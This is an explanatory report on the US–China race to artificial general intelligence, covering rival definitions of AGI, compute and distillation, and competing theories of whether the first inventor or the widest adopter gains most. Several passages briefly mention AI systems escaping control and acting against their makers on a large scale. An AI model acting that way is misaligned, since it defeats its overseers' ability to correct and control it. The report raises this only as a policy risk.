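# The race to AGI between the United States and China, and who gains from it

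## What the race is about and what counts as a benefit

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable AI systems. It is named for AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most or all mental work, because many people expect one of the two countries to build it first. The main American competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the main Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Other countries build models too, but *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), an analysis by the American bank JPMorganChase, describes the contest as "fundamentally a two-country race", with the United States ahead in the strongest models.

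The United States and China are probably not pursuing the same goal, though the word "race" suggests they are. JPMorganChase's analysts think the two governments are making different bets. The American government is betting on frontier models (the most capable models at a given date), in the belief that the best technology brings a lasting strategic advantage. The Chinese government is betting that wide adoption, cheap models and AI built into machines will matter more in the end. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, makes a similar case and adds that Chinese developers talk less about AGI, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, draws a more cautious contrast, saying that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does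 not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, defines it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". OpenAI's definition concerns output, and a system could meet it while still failing at many tasks, whereas lacking a single cognitive ability would disqualify a system under Hassabis's definition.

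The two definitions give different dates. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there." A month later Hassabis put AGI at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had said in December 2025 that it could still be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030 or possibly sooner. He thinks today's systems lack, among other things, the ability to keep learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, none of which OpenAI's charter explicitly requires.

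Brockman may be early even by his own company's standard. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The article breaks the charter's definition into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing each step. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. The charter's definition calls for a comparison with people, which these scores don't provide, but they are hard to reconcile with a system that already does most paid work better than humans.

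Outside researchers criticized the claim on two grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That objection matters under Hassabis's definition but has little force under OpenAI's. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticized the charter's definition, arguing that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and labour markets. If she is right, the same system could qualify as AGI in an economy of office workers but not in one where most people do manual work. OpenAI's wording does not settle whether manual work counts at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

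Most writing on the race uses a meaning somewhere between the two: AI able to do most or all of the cognitive work that people can do. Authors set this threshold differently, which affects who they would say has won. According to Brockman, an American company reached it in September 2026, while Hassabis thinks the race has two or three years left. CNAS adds that AGI may not arrive as a single event or in a way outsiders can observe, in which case the race would have no visible end.

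Analysts usually ask about the lead, meaning how many months one country's best AI is ahead of the other's. One way to measure it is to count the months between an American model first reaching a given score on a test and a Chinese model doing the same. The answer depends on the test and on whether the count includes models that companies use internally but have not released.

### Building a model and using it

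To build a frontier model, a company needs data, researchers and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas to train Astra, Fried reports. In training, the chips process an enormous body of text, code and images and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the material well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts.

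Much of the spending on AI development goes to finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to other work, including trial runs, artificial training data and basic research. A rival that learns which ideas succeeded could skip many of the failures. It might learn from publications, or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that copies in this way should spend a larger share of its R&D compute budget on final runs. Denain and Wu checked two Chinese companies. MiniMax's share was about 23%, as expected of a company that copies, but Z.ai's was about 12%, close to OpenAI's. Leaving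 out one family of MiniMax video models lowers its share to about 12% as well, though that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu call the evidence, which covers only three companies, inconclusive.

Running a trained model is called inference. Each question to a chatbot, or each form that an AI agent fills in, takes some compute. Most of the top American companies keep their models on servers they control and sell access, while most of the leading Chinese companies publish theirs as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run without asking the maker. The maker cannot recall a model after publishing it. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Such spending is likely to grow, because recent improvements have come increasingly from letting a model compute for longer before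 it answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Building a model and using it are separate stages because different people do them, often in different countries, and need different things to succeed. A small number of specialists build a model once. Hospital managers, accountants and factory engineers who have never trained a model then put it to work, and they may have to rewrite procedures and retrain staff before it saves them anything. Economists would call such a model a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, most industries use but benefit from only after they reorganise around it. Hassabis compares AGI to electricity and fire. According to CNAS, a state that had AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes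 that could prove unworkable.

Writers on the race use "diffusion" to mean either adoption, the spread of AI through one country's firms and households, or technology transfer, the movement of know-how from one country to another. The US government wants a lot of adoption at home and very little technology transfer to China, so "faster diffusion" can be good or bad news for Washington depending on which is meant.

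### Four kinds of benefit

A country can gain from AI in at least four ways, and arguments about who wins often slide from one to another.

Company profits and the tax on them are the easiest benefits to see. The profits go to the firms that sell models or supply chips and data centres, and the tax goes mostly to the governments where those firms book their profits.

Gains to users are harder to measure. Someone who pays $20 a month for a service worth $100 to them is $80 better off, but this gain, which economists call consumer surplus, doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* counts almost a billion users of general-purpose AI, and many of them live far from either country's laboratories.

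Growth in national output is the rise in what a whole economy produces. It overlaps with profits, which are part of national income, so adding the two would count some money twice.

The fourth benefit is military and diplomatic power. A country can use AI that finds unknown software flaws to protect its own networks or break into another's, and JPMorganChase's analysts think one such model could widen the gap between states overnight. A country can also gain diplomatic power by selling AI systems that other countries depend on, or by being able to withhold them.

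A made-up example shows how these benefits can go to different countries. Suppose a car-parts factory in Germany pays an American company €1 million a year for a model that plans its production, and the model cuts the factory's costs by €5 million. The €1 million is American revenue, but some of it covers the cost of running the model, which may include paying for a data centre in Frankfurt. The factory may keep the other €4 million, raise wages or cut prices, which would pass part of the gain to customers in France or China. If it uses the savings to make more parts, German output rises. The US government gains power over the factory, because it could order the company to cut off access to the model.

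Now suppose the factory downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The Chinese developer earns little or nothing, Germany keeps nearly all the savings, and nobody abroad can switch the model off. If the servers contain Nvidia chips, an American company still makes a sale. Something similar has already happened in the United States, where Airbnb gets cheaper customer service from a model that Alibaba paid to build. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he called "fast and cheap", according to Brookings.

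The race could also bring losses. CNAS lists faster growth, new military capabilities and influence over the world's information among the ways AGI could shift power between the two countries. It also lists loss of control, where AI systems act against their makers' intentions on a large scale. The damage could spread beyond the country that caused it.

### Chronology

- **July 2017:** China's State Council, the country's cabinet, publishes a national AI plan that aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
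- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that comes close to the best American models then on sale.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- **August 2025:** China's State Council issues its "AI Plus" guidelines, which push AI into industry, science, health care and other fields.
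- **May 2026:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing and discuss AI.
- **September 2026:** They meet again in Washington.
- **November 2026:** On the 16th the Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips, a date that Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives. On the 19th the two presidents hold their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects a fourth in Miami in December.

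### Four views of who gains

One view is that the first country to reach AGI will take most of the gains, because it will use AI to research and build better AI and pull further ahead. A second is that the country that puts AI to work fastest will gain most, even if another country built it, much as a country could grow rich on electricity without having invented the dynamo. A third is that most of the gain goes to users everywhere, because competition and free models push prices down. A fourth is that racing leaves both countries worse off, because each takes risks to keep up with the other. This last view is compatible with the others, since a country might take most of the gains and still end up poorer or less safe than if neither had raced.

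These views differ largely on factual questions. A lead of a few months is worth much less than one of several years, unless it compounds, so the case for the first view rests on how long the American lead is, whether export controls and secrecy can preserve it, and whether using AI to do AI research widens it. If rivals catch up quickly, who benefits depends more on how fast each country's firms and public services adopt the AI available to them. It also depends on institutional capacity, the ability of a country's government, law, firms and public to change rules, jobs and welfare arrangements when a technology requires it. The third view also requires that the leading country keep selling its best models abroad, or giving them away, once it has a reason to keep them for itself.

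## The view that the first country to AGI takes most of the gains

The idea that a lead in AI could settle the balance of power between states predates the present race. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for whoever holds them "to achieve complete world domination". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, which is a higher bar than AGI.

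People who want the United States to race rarely use Bostrom's term, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "robust military superiority" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and proposes that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy. In May 2026 Anthropic said it hoped that export controls and curbs on distillation would give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028. Both policies would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

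The American government adopted a version of this view in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan's introduction claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, compares the approach to the race for the atomic bomb and the space race, with the United States going as fast as it can while denying its rival chips and technology. The comparison fits only in part, because a working bomb was a clear finish line, while an ecosystem includes customers and developers as well as the best model and can keep growing or shrinking for decades. The plan is a better example of the belief that the leader takes most of the gains than of the belief that one invention decides who gets them.

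Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a bold case for this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", though a country could gain one kind of advantage without the other.

### The military route

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion once AI can do the work of AI researchers, with systems improving rapidly from roughly human level to superintelligence. The country that got there would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could make decades of progress in weapons in a few years. Robots would then staff the factories, and he imagines them producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

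He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of a few decades matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, which he counts as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

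Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the 20-to-30-year technological lead that the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast. To match the coalition's lead, weapons development would have to run 10 to 15 times faster than it does now if the lead were two years, and 80 to 120 times faster if it were three months. The coalition also won with weapons it had already built in quantity and crews it had already trained, so testing, manufacturing and training would have to speed up as well as design. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down. Hacking is an exception to the manufacturing requirement because software needs no factory, and his argument that a few months could be enough relies heavily on superhuman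 hacking that could shut down an older military.

His hardest claim to accept is that the leading country could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and mass-produced interceptors could stop any that were left. Each of these may be possible, but the attacker would need all of them to work together the first time, against a rival who had seen the danger coming, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The leading country might be 95% sure of success and still not dare to try. It would then have a large military advantage, but not a decisive one in Bostrom's sense.

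*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that existing military and political realities limit the value of AGI's decisions, even though these could be smarter than people's and would certainly be faster. A commander who picks the best target in a second still has to wait for the aircraft to get there. This is a good objection if AGI only gives advice, but it has less force against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the AI also designs and builds the aircraft.

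*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that superintelligence has no sharp threshold, so the United States would not gain supremacy by reaching it a week before China. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and China would probably keep its standing if its AI stayed nearly as good. The same applies to AGI. If Brockman was right that OpenAI reached it in September 2026, the first month of American AGI did not bring anything like military dominance. A false belief in a winner-takes-all threshold can still be dangerous, because RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) argues that states acting on such expectations may misread each other.

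### The economic route

Aschenbrenner says little about economics beyond predicting that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that, within a decade at most, the leader's output would dwarf the laggard's. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out why that might happen. He calls the essay speculative. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone, and he leaves aside the chance that others would attack it first.

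In recent history, economic growth has been roughly exponential, meaning that output rises by about the same percentage each year. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI could break this pattern by letting countries turn extra output into labour. Today a country can turn extra output into machines and buildings, but not easily into workers, who take about two decades to raise. As machines accumulate around a limited workforce, each new one adds less output than the last. With AGI, and robots for the physical work, a firm could add labour by buying chips and robots, then use the extra output to buy more of them.

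That loop alone would give fast growth but not necessarily accelerating growth, since doubling the workers and machines roughly doubles output. Growth accelerates when some of the new labour does research, because better technology makes every worker and machine more productive, so the next doubling takes less time. Davidson calls the result superexponential growth and attributes it to the new loop combined with the feedback loops that economies already have. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

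He illustrates the idea with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation assumes only that a country's growth rate equals k times its output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate.

Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, so the larger grows at 2% in the first year and the smaller at 1%. After 40 years, the larger country's output is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller's is 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 6, and the gap then widens quickly.

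| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so it can describe only a period of acceleration that ends when technological progress or resources run out. Davidson's argument requires the acceleration to last until output doubles every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that it could continue until output doubles in weeks.

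Davidson explains the same effect in footnotes in terms of time. If the leader's economy is 50% larger and both countries grow at 3% a year, the laggard needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, the laggard stays 14 years behind, but the ratio between the two economies rises as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

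The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt the premise that AI will soon bring very fast economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) collects predictions from the AI industry, including Amodei's 10 to 15% a year and Aschenbrenner's 30% or more. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline. They note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

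Davidson's leader needs much faster growth than that, because an economy that doubles every two years grows at about 41% a year. If both countries in his example grew at 4.5%, the leader's 14 years would produce a gap of about 85% rather than 50%, which is still far from domination. Moll and Imas don't cover 2080 or 2100, so they don't refute his long-run argument. But their work makes it much less likely that the first country to AGI would outgrow the others soon afterwards, and a long wait would give those countries time to catch up.

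### Four objections and Davidson's replies

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it used only its own output, but countries trade. If they trade freely, the larger bloc grows faster, whatever the size of its members. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so a bloc made up of everyone else would have 75% and would outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and changes the condition to require that a country or bloc first have more than half of world output. It could then stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them, or threaten to stop in order to get better terms.

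He thinks the United States could pass that mark because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is about 1 to 3 today. Multiplying American output by eight would make the ratio 8 to 3, or about 72% of the total. The same calculation takes China from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, or two thirds of the total.

Britain is a weaker precedent than the 72% suggests. According to Davidson's footnote, its share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and more than half of that period came before the industrial revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760. Britain also started with a tiny share and never came near half. The precedent shows that a technological leader can multiply its relative size, but not that a country that already has a quarter of the world economy can do so, or do it quickly.

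To meet Davidson's condition, American output would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's, which is less than the full eightfold rise. That would take 11 or 12 years if the ratio grew by 10% a year, and about 55 years at 2%. A group of countries could start sooner, since by Davidson's count the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

His second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Chips pass through many countries on the way to a data centre, and American firms would struggle to replace ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that a leader could withstand losing that trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also withdraw gradually, and with output doubling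 every year, it would recover quickly even from a bad setback.

The reply assumes that the damage would be equal on both sides, which it might not be. If the United States cut itself off, it would lose access to ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC when its growth under AGI depended on chips more than ever. It would be in a stronger position if the Netherlands and Taiwan belonged to its bloc.

Copying is the objection Davidson finds hardest to answer. A leader has to discover new technology, whereas the countries behind it can buy it, take it apart or steal it, as Japan and China did with richer countries' technology for much of the twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to copy. Davidson thinks that OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made such systems much easier for others to reproduce, even though the company published little more than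 a graph of results. Selling access to a model also makes it possible for others to train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and competitors can take apart robots sold abroad.

Ordinary trade would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AGI is most valuable when it can use them. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. If several American AI companies competed for the factory's business, the factory might keep most of the profit.

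To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid its companies from making sales that would enrich them and the country, accepting a smaller world economy in exchange for a larger share of it. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks it could happen if a small group seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to control the economy, or if the United States and its allies acted together to outgrow authoritarian countries, building on the existing export controls on chips.

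Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, since a company can refuse harmful sales more easily than a country can. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. The world has roughly $400 trillion of it. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its stock every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against that happening soon after AGI.

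Whether other countries could keep up by copying the leader depends on how far their AI lags and for how long, two points that came up in a dispute under the forum copy of Davidson's essay. One commenter argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if the leader's research ran 100 times faster, copies would be obsolete before anyone finished them. Davidson replied that copiers would have AI too, and that designing a product from clues is easier than starting from nothing. The commenter then supposed that only one country had superintelligence and the next was six months behind. Davidson conceded that this gap might be like having a thousand times more researchers, each thinking four times faster, and that Germany might fail to keep up. But he added that once the rapid software progress ended, Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up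 if the physical economy still took many more years to build.

The answer therefore depends on how fast factories and robots can multiply during the lead. In the essay, Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, though he later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought. Suppose that for six months US output grew as fast as its capital while output in the rest of the world stayed constant. If capital doubled every year, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 32%. If it doubled every month, the share would pass 95%. A six-month lead could thus bring a modest gain or economic dominance, and nobody has yet observed an economy that would show which to expect. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports a similar split in its simulations, with some early leads closing and others compounding.

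The fourth objection is that a winning bloc could itself split. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why a bloc's members might start anyway. People sometimes take such risks, as coup plotters do, and AI might let the members make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on the replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. A single government can prevent a split, but no single country has half of world output. The American alliance does, but it would have to rely on ideology, or on promises nobody has yet found a way to enforce, while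 its members were becoming extremely rich and needed one another less.

### Unclaimed resources

Davidson's second argument is that a country could take resources that nobody owns yet, such as the high seas and, above all, the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that controlled the solar system would control more than 99.9% of the resources within reach. This argument does not depend on accelerating growth.

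Davidson doesn't claim that a small lead would be enough to do this. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries realised what was at stake, and its share of output would then stay the same. It could take more if the first country to reach the resources could keep the others out, which he thinks is plausible but unsettled.

Even a share of space resources proportional to a country's output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country reaches 90% of world output through better technology. Eventually technology hits its limits and the others catch up. But if the country takes 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others will lack the energy and materials to match its output, even with equal technology. Such a seizure would be hard to reconcile with Davidson's hope that a country could become dominant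 without breaking international norms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate outer space, and the states left with 10% would have a strong reason to insist on it.

He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he does not know whether it would. This is a much weaker claim than that the first to AGI wins. He thinks the most likely form of that effort is an American-led coalition that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, in which case the winner would be a group of countries.

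### From AGI to power

Both routes assume that a country with AGI could turn it into weapons or output. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, examines that step. Stokes takes AGI as given and asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China. He concludes that dominance would not follow automatically, since AGI would still have to be worth its cost, and names five ways the balance could shift.

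The first is growth and productive capacity, which is Davidson's route. The cost condition matters here because a system that does an accountant's job at twice the accountant's salary would not add to growth. Growth also needs robots and electricity, and China is strong in both, so the first country to build AGI may not be the one that can produce the most with it. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Davidson says that a need for a massive industrial build-up would favour China.

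The second mechanism is influence over the global information environment. If people everywhere use one country's AI to answer their questions, that country gains some control over what they read and believe. But other countries can choose between suppliers, and China already has ways to reach them. Its Belt and Road programme has built fibre-optic cables and data centres across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the CNAS newsletter *Sharper* (2026). Stokes recommends that the United States offer alternatives that are compatible with democracy and don't restrict other countries' choices more than necessary. This would be unnecessary if having the best model were enough to win every customer.

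Stokes differs most from Aschenbrenner on his third mechanism, new military capabilities. He divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. The last phase happens only if the country in second place can survive the third. Stokes does not expect a rival to do nothing. He recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and that American officials run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from building it. However, Washington might not notice when China is close to AGI. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026) reports that Stokes thinks an AGI project is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear one, because chips, data centres and skilled staff have ordinary civilian uses and don't prove that a secret programme exists.

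The fourth mechanism, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, can make being first a disadvantage, because the leader would be running the most capable systems before anyone had experience with them. This risk is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a long lead. In his view, a country two years ahead could give up six months of its lead to make its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not.

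Finally, Stokes wants Washington to set up programmes that cushion AGI's effects on society, so that cohesion does not deteriorate at home or abroad. A government facing mass unemployment and angry voters might have to slow the use of AGI in the industries that were supposed to make the country richer, while a rival with an older model and a calmer public could keep deploying its own.

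## The view that the country that adopts AI fastest gains most

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the fullest case that a country gains more from adopting a technology widely than from inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he asks why industrial revolutions let some great powers overtake others. Many earlier scholars favoured the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and turning the profits into power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner described this as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a line that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes in its review of Ding's book. A government that believes this theory will guard its inventions, pay for advanced research and train a small number of outstanding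 experts.

Ding thinks the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. He adds to the usual definition that such a technology keeps improving and works together with other inventions. To see why breadth could matter so much, suppose one country invents an industry that makes up 3% of its output, and the industry then doubles in size, so total output rises by 3%. Its rival invents nothing, but uses a new kind of machine in industries that make up 80% of its output and gets 10% more from each, so its total output rises by 8%.

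The rival also needs people in each of those industries who understand the technology well enough to fit it to their work. Ding calls the schools, courses and associations that train them "skill infrastructure", and makes it the main part of his explanation. In the podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), he told Kaiser Kuo that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on the channels between Silicon Valley and places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

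### Three industrial revolutions

In the first industrial revolution, Britain was both a leading inventor and the widest adopter. British inventors built the early steam engines and spinning machines, but Ding stresses that the most advanced economies all competed to make the breakthroughs. The French chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet, for instance, developed chlorine bleaching for cloth. Ding attributes Britain's rise to how widely its industries took up machinery and the factory system. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures. Most of these institutes opened in the 1820s or later, decades after the first steam-powered cotton mills, which fits Ding's claim that the gains from a general-purpose technology arrive long after its invention.

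The second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth century, is better evidence for Ding's view because the United States replaced Britain as the leading economy even though Germany was the more celebrated inventor. Germany had the best-known chemists and strong scientific education. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a New Yorker article that Ding's publisher quotes. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that any part fits any product of the same model. A mechanic who had learned the method in a gun factory could use it to make sewing machines or bicycles. American companies also applied basic chemical processes on a large scale across many industries. Congress had helped increase the supply of engineers by giving the states land in 1862 to fund colleges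 that taught practical subjects.

Japan was the challenger in the third revolution, the one based on computers. Its firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and by the leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. American firms adopted computers more quickly and in more industries, while in Japan computers did too little to change services such as shops and banks. Ding credits American universities, which had created computer science degrees and so trained many more people who could write and adapt software. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom did not come until the 1990s.

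### Narayanan, Kapoor and Froman on the wrong finish line

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies enormously, but over decades. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan puts two stages between inventing a model and reorganising work around it. First, companies turn the model into products, such as an AI code editor, and then some people begin to use them, for instance to write simple apps. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

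Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AGI itself in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on their website. Like CNAS, they doubt that its arrival would be as obvious as an atomic explosion. They also expect it to have no immediate effect, because industries would need many complementary innovations before AGI made them more productive. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act differently.

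In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, published in October 2025, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suspects that the United States is pursuing the wrong goal. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at perhaps three to six months at the time, and Froman asks what the winner could do in those months that would put it in a fundamentally different position. He attributes the two countries' different strategies to incentives. American companies, he thinks, make chatbots and office software because those bring the quickest profits, while the Chinese government has a plan for AI in industry and backs it with rewards and penalties. He grants that both strategies have merits. The Cipher Brief claims more firmly that a country gains economically by being first to spread AI across its industries rather than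 by being first to build the best model.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five races between the two countries, including one to innovate, one to bring AI into national security organisations and one to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption. They do not choose between inventing and adopting AI. A country could lead in some of the races and trail in others.

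Governments pay more attention to invention than to adoption, which is odd if adoption matters so much. In a reply to reviewers, Ding attributes this partly to lobbying. The narrow group that gains a lot from policies promoting one industry has a stronger reason to lobby than the many people who each gain a little from policies that spread a technology.

### Whether AGI could speed up its own adoption

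Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and the reasons show what AGI might change. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and the owner had to put every machine where a shaft could reach it. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a large motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building and engineers who knew how to design one.

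If AGI can do most cognitive work, it can do the engineering work needed to adopt it. Its owner could start a thousand copies of the same AI engineer on the first day, without waiting for colleges to train a generation of specialists. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of four reviews of Ding's book by Drezner and others, with a reply from Ding, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers, so that its own replication could drive its spread. Ding's reply does not address this question. The possibility threatens the centre of his theory, because if AI can supply the skills, a country with weak engineering schools could adopt it as fast as one with strong schools.

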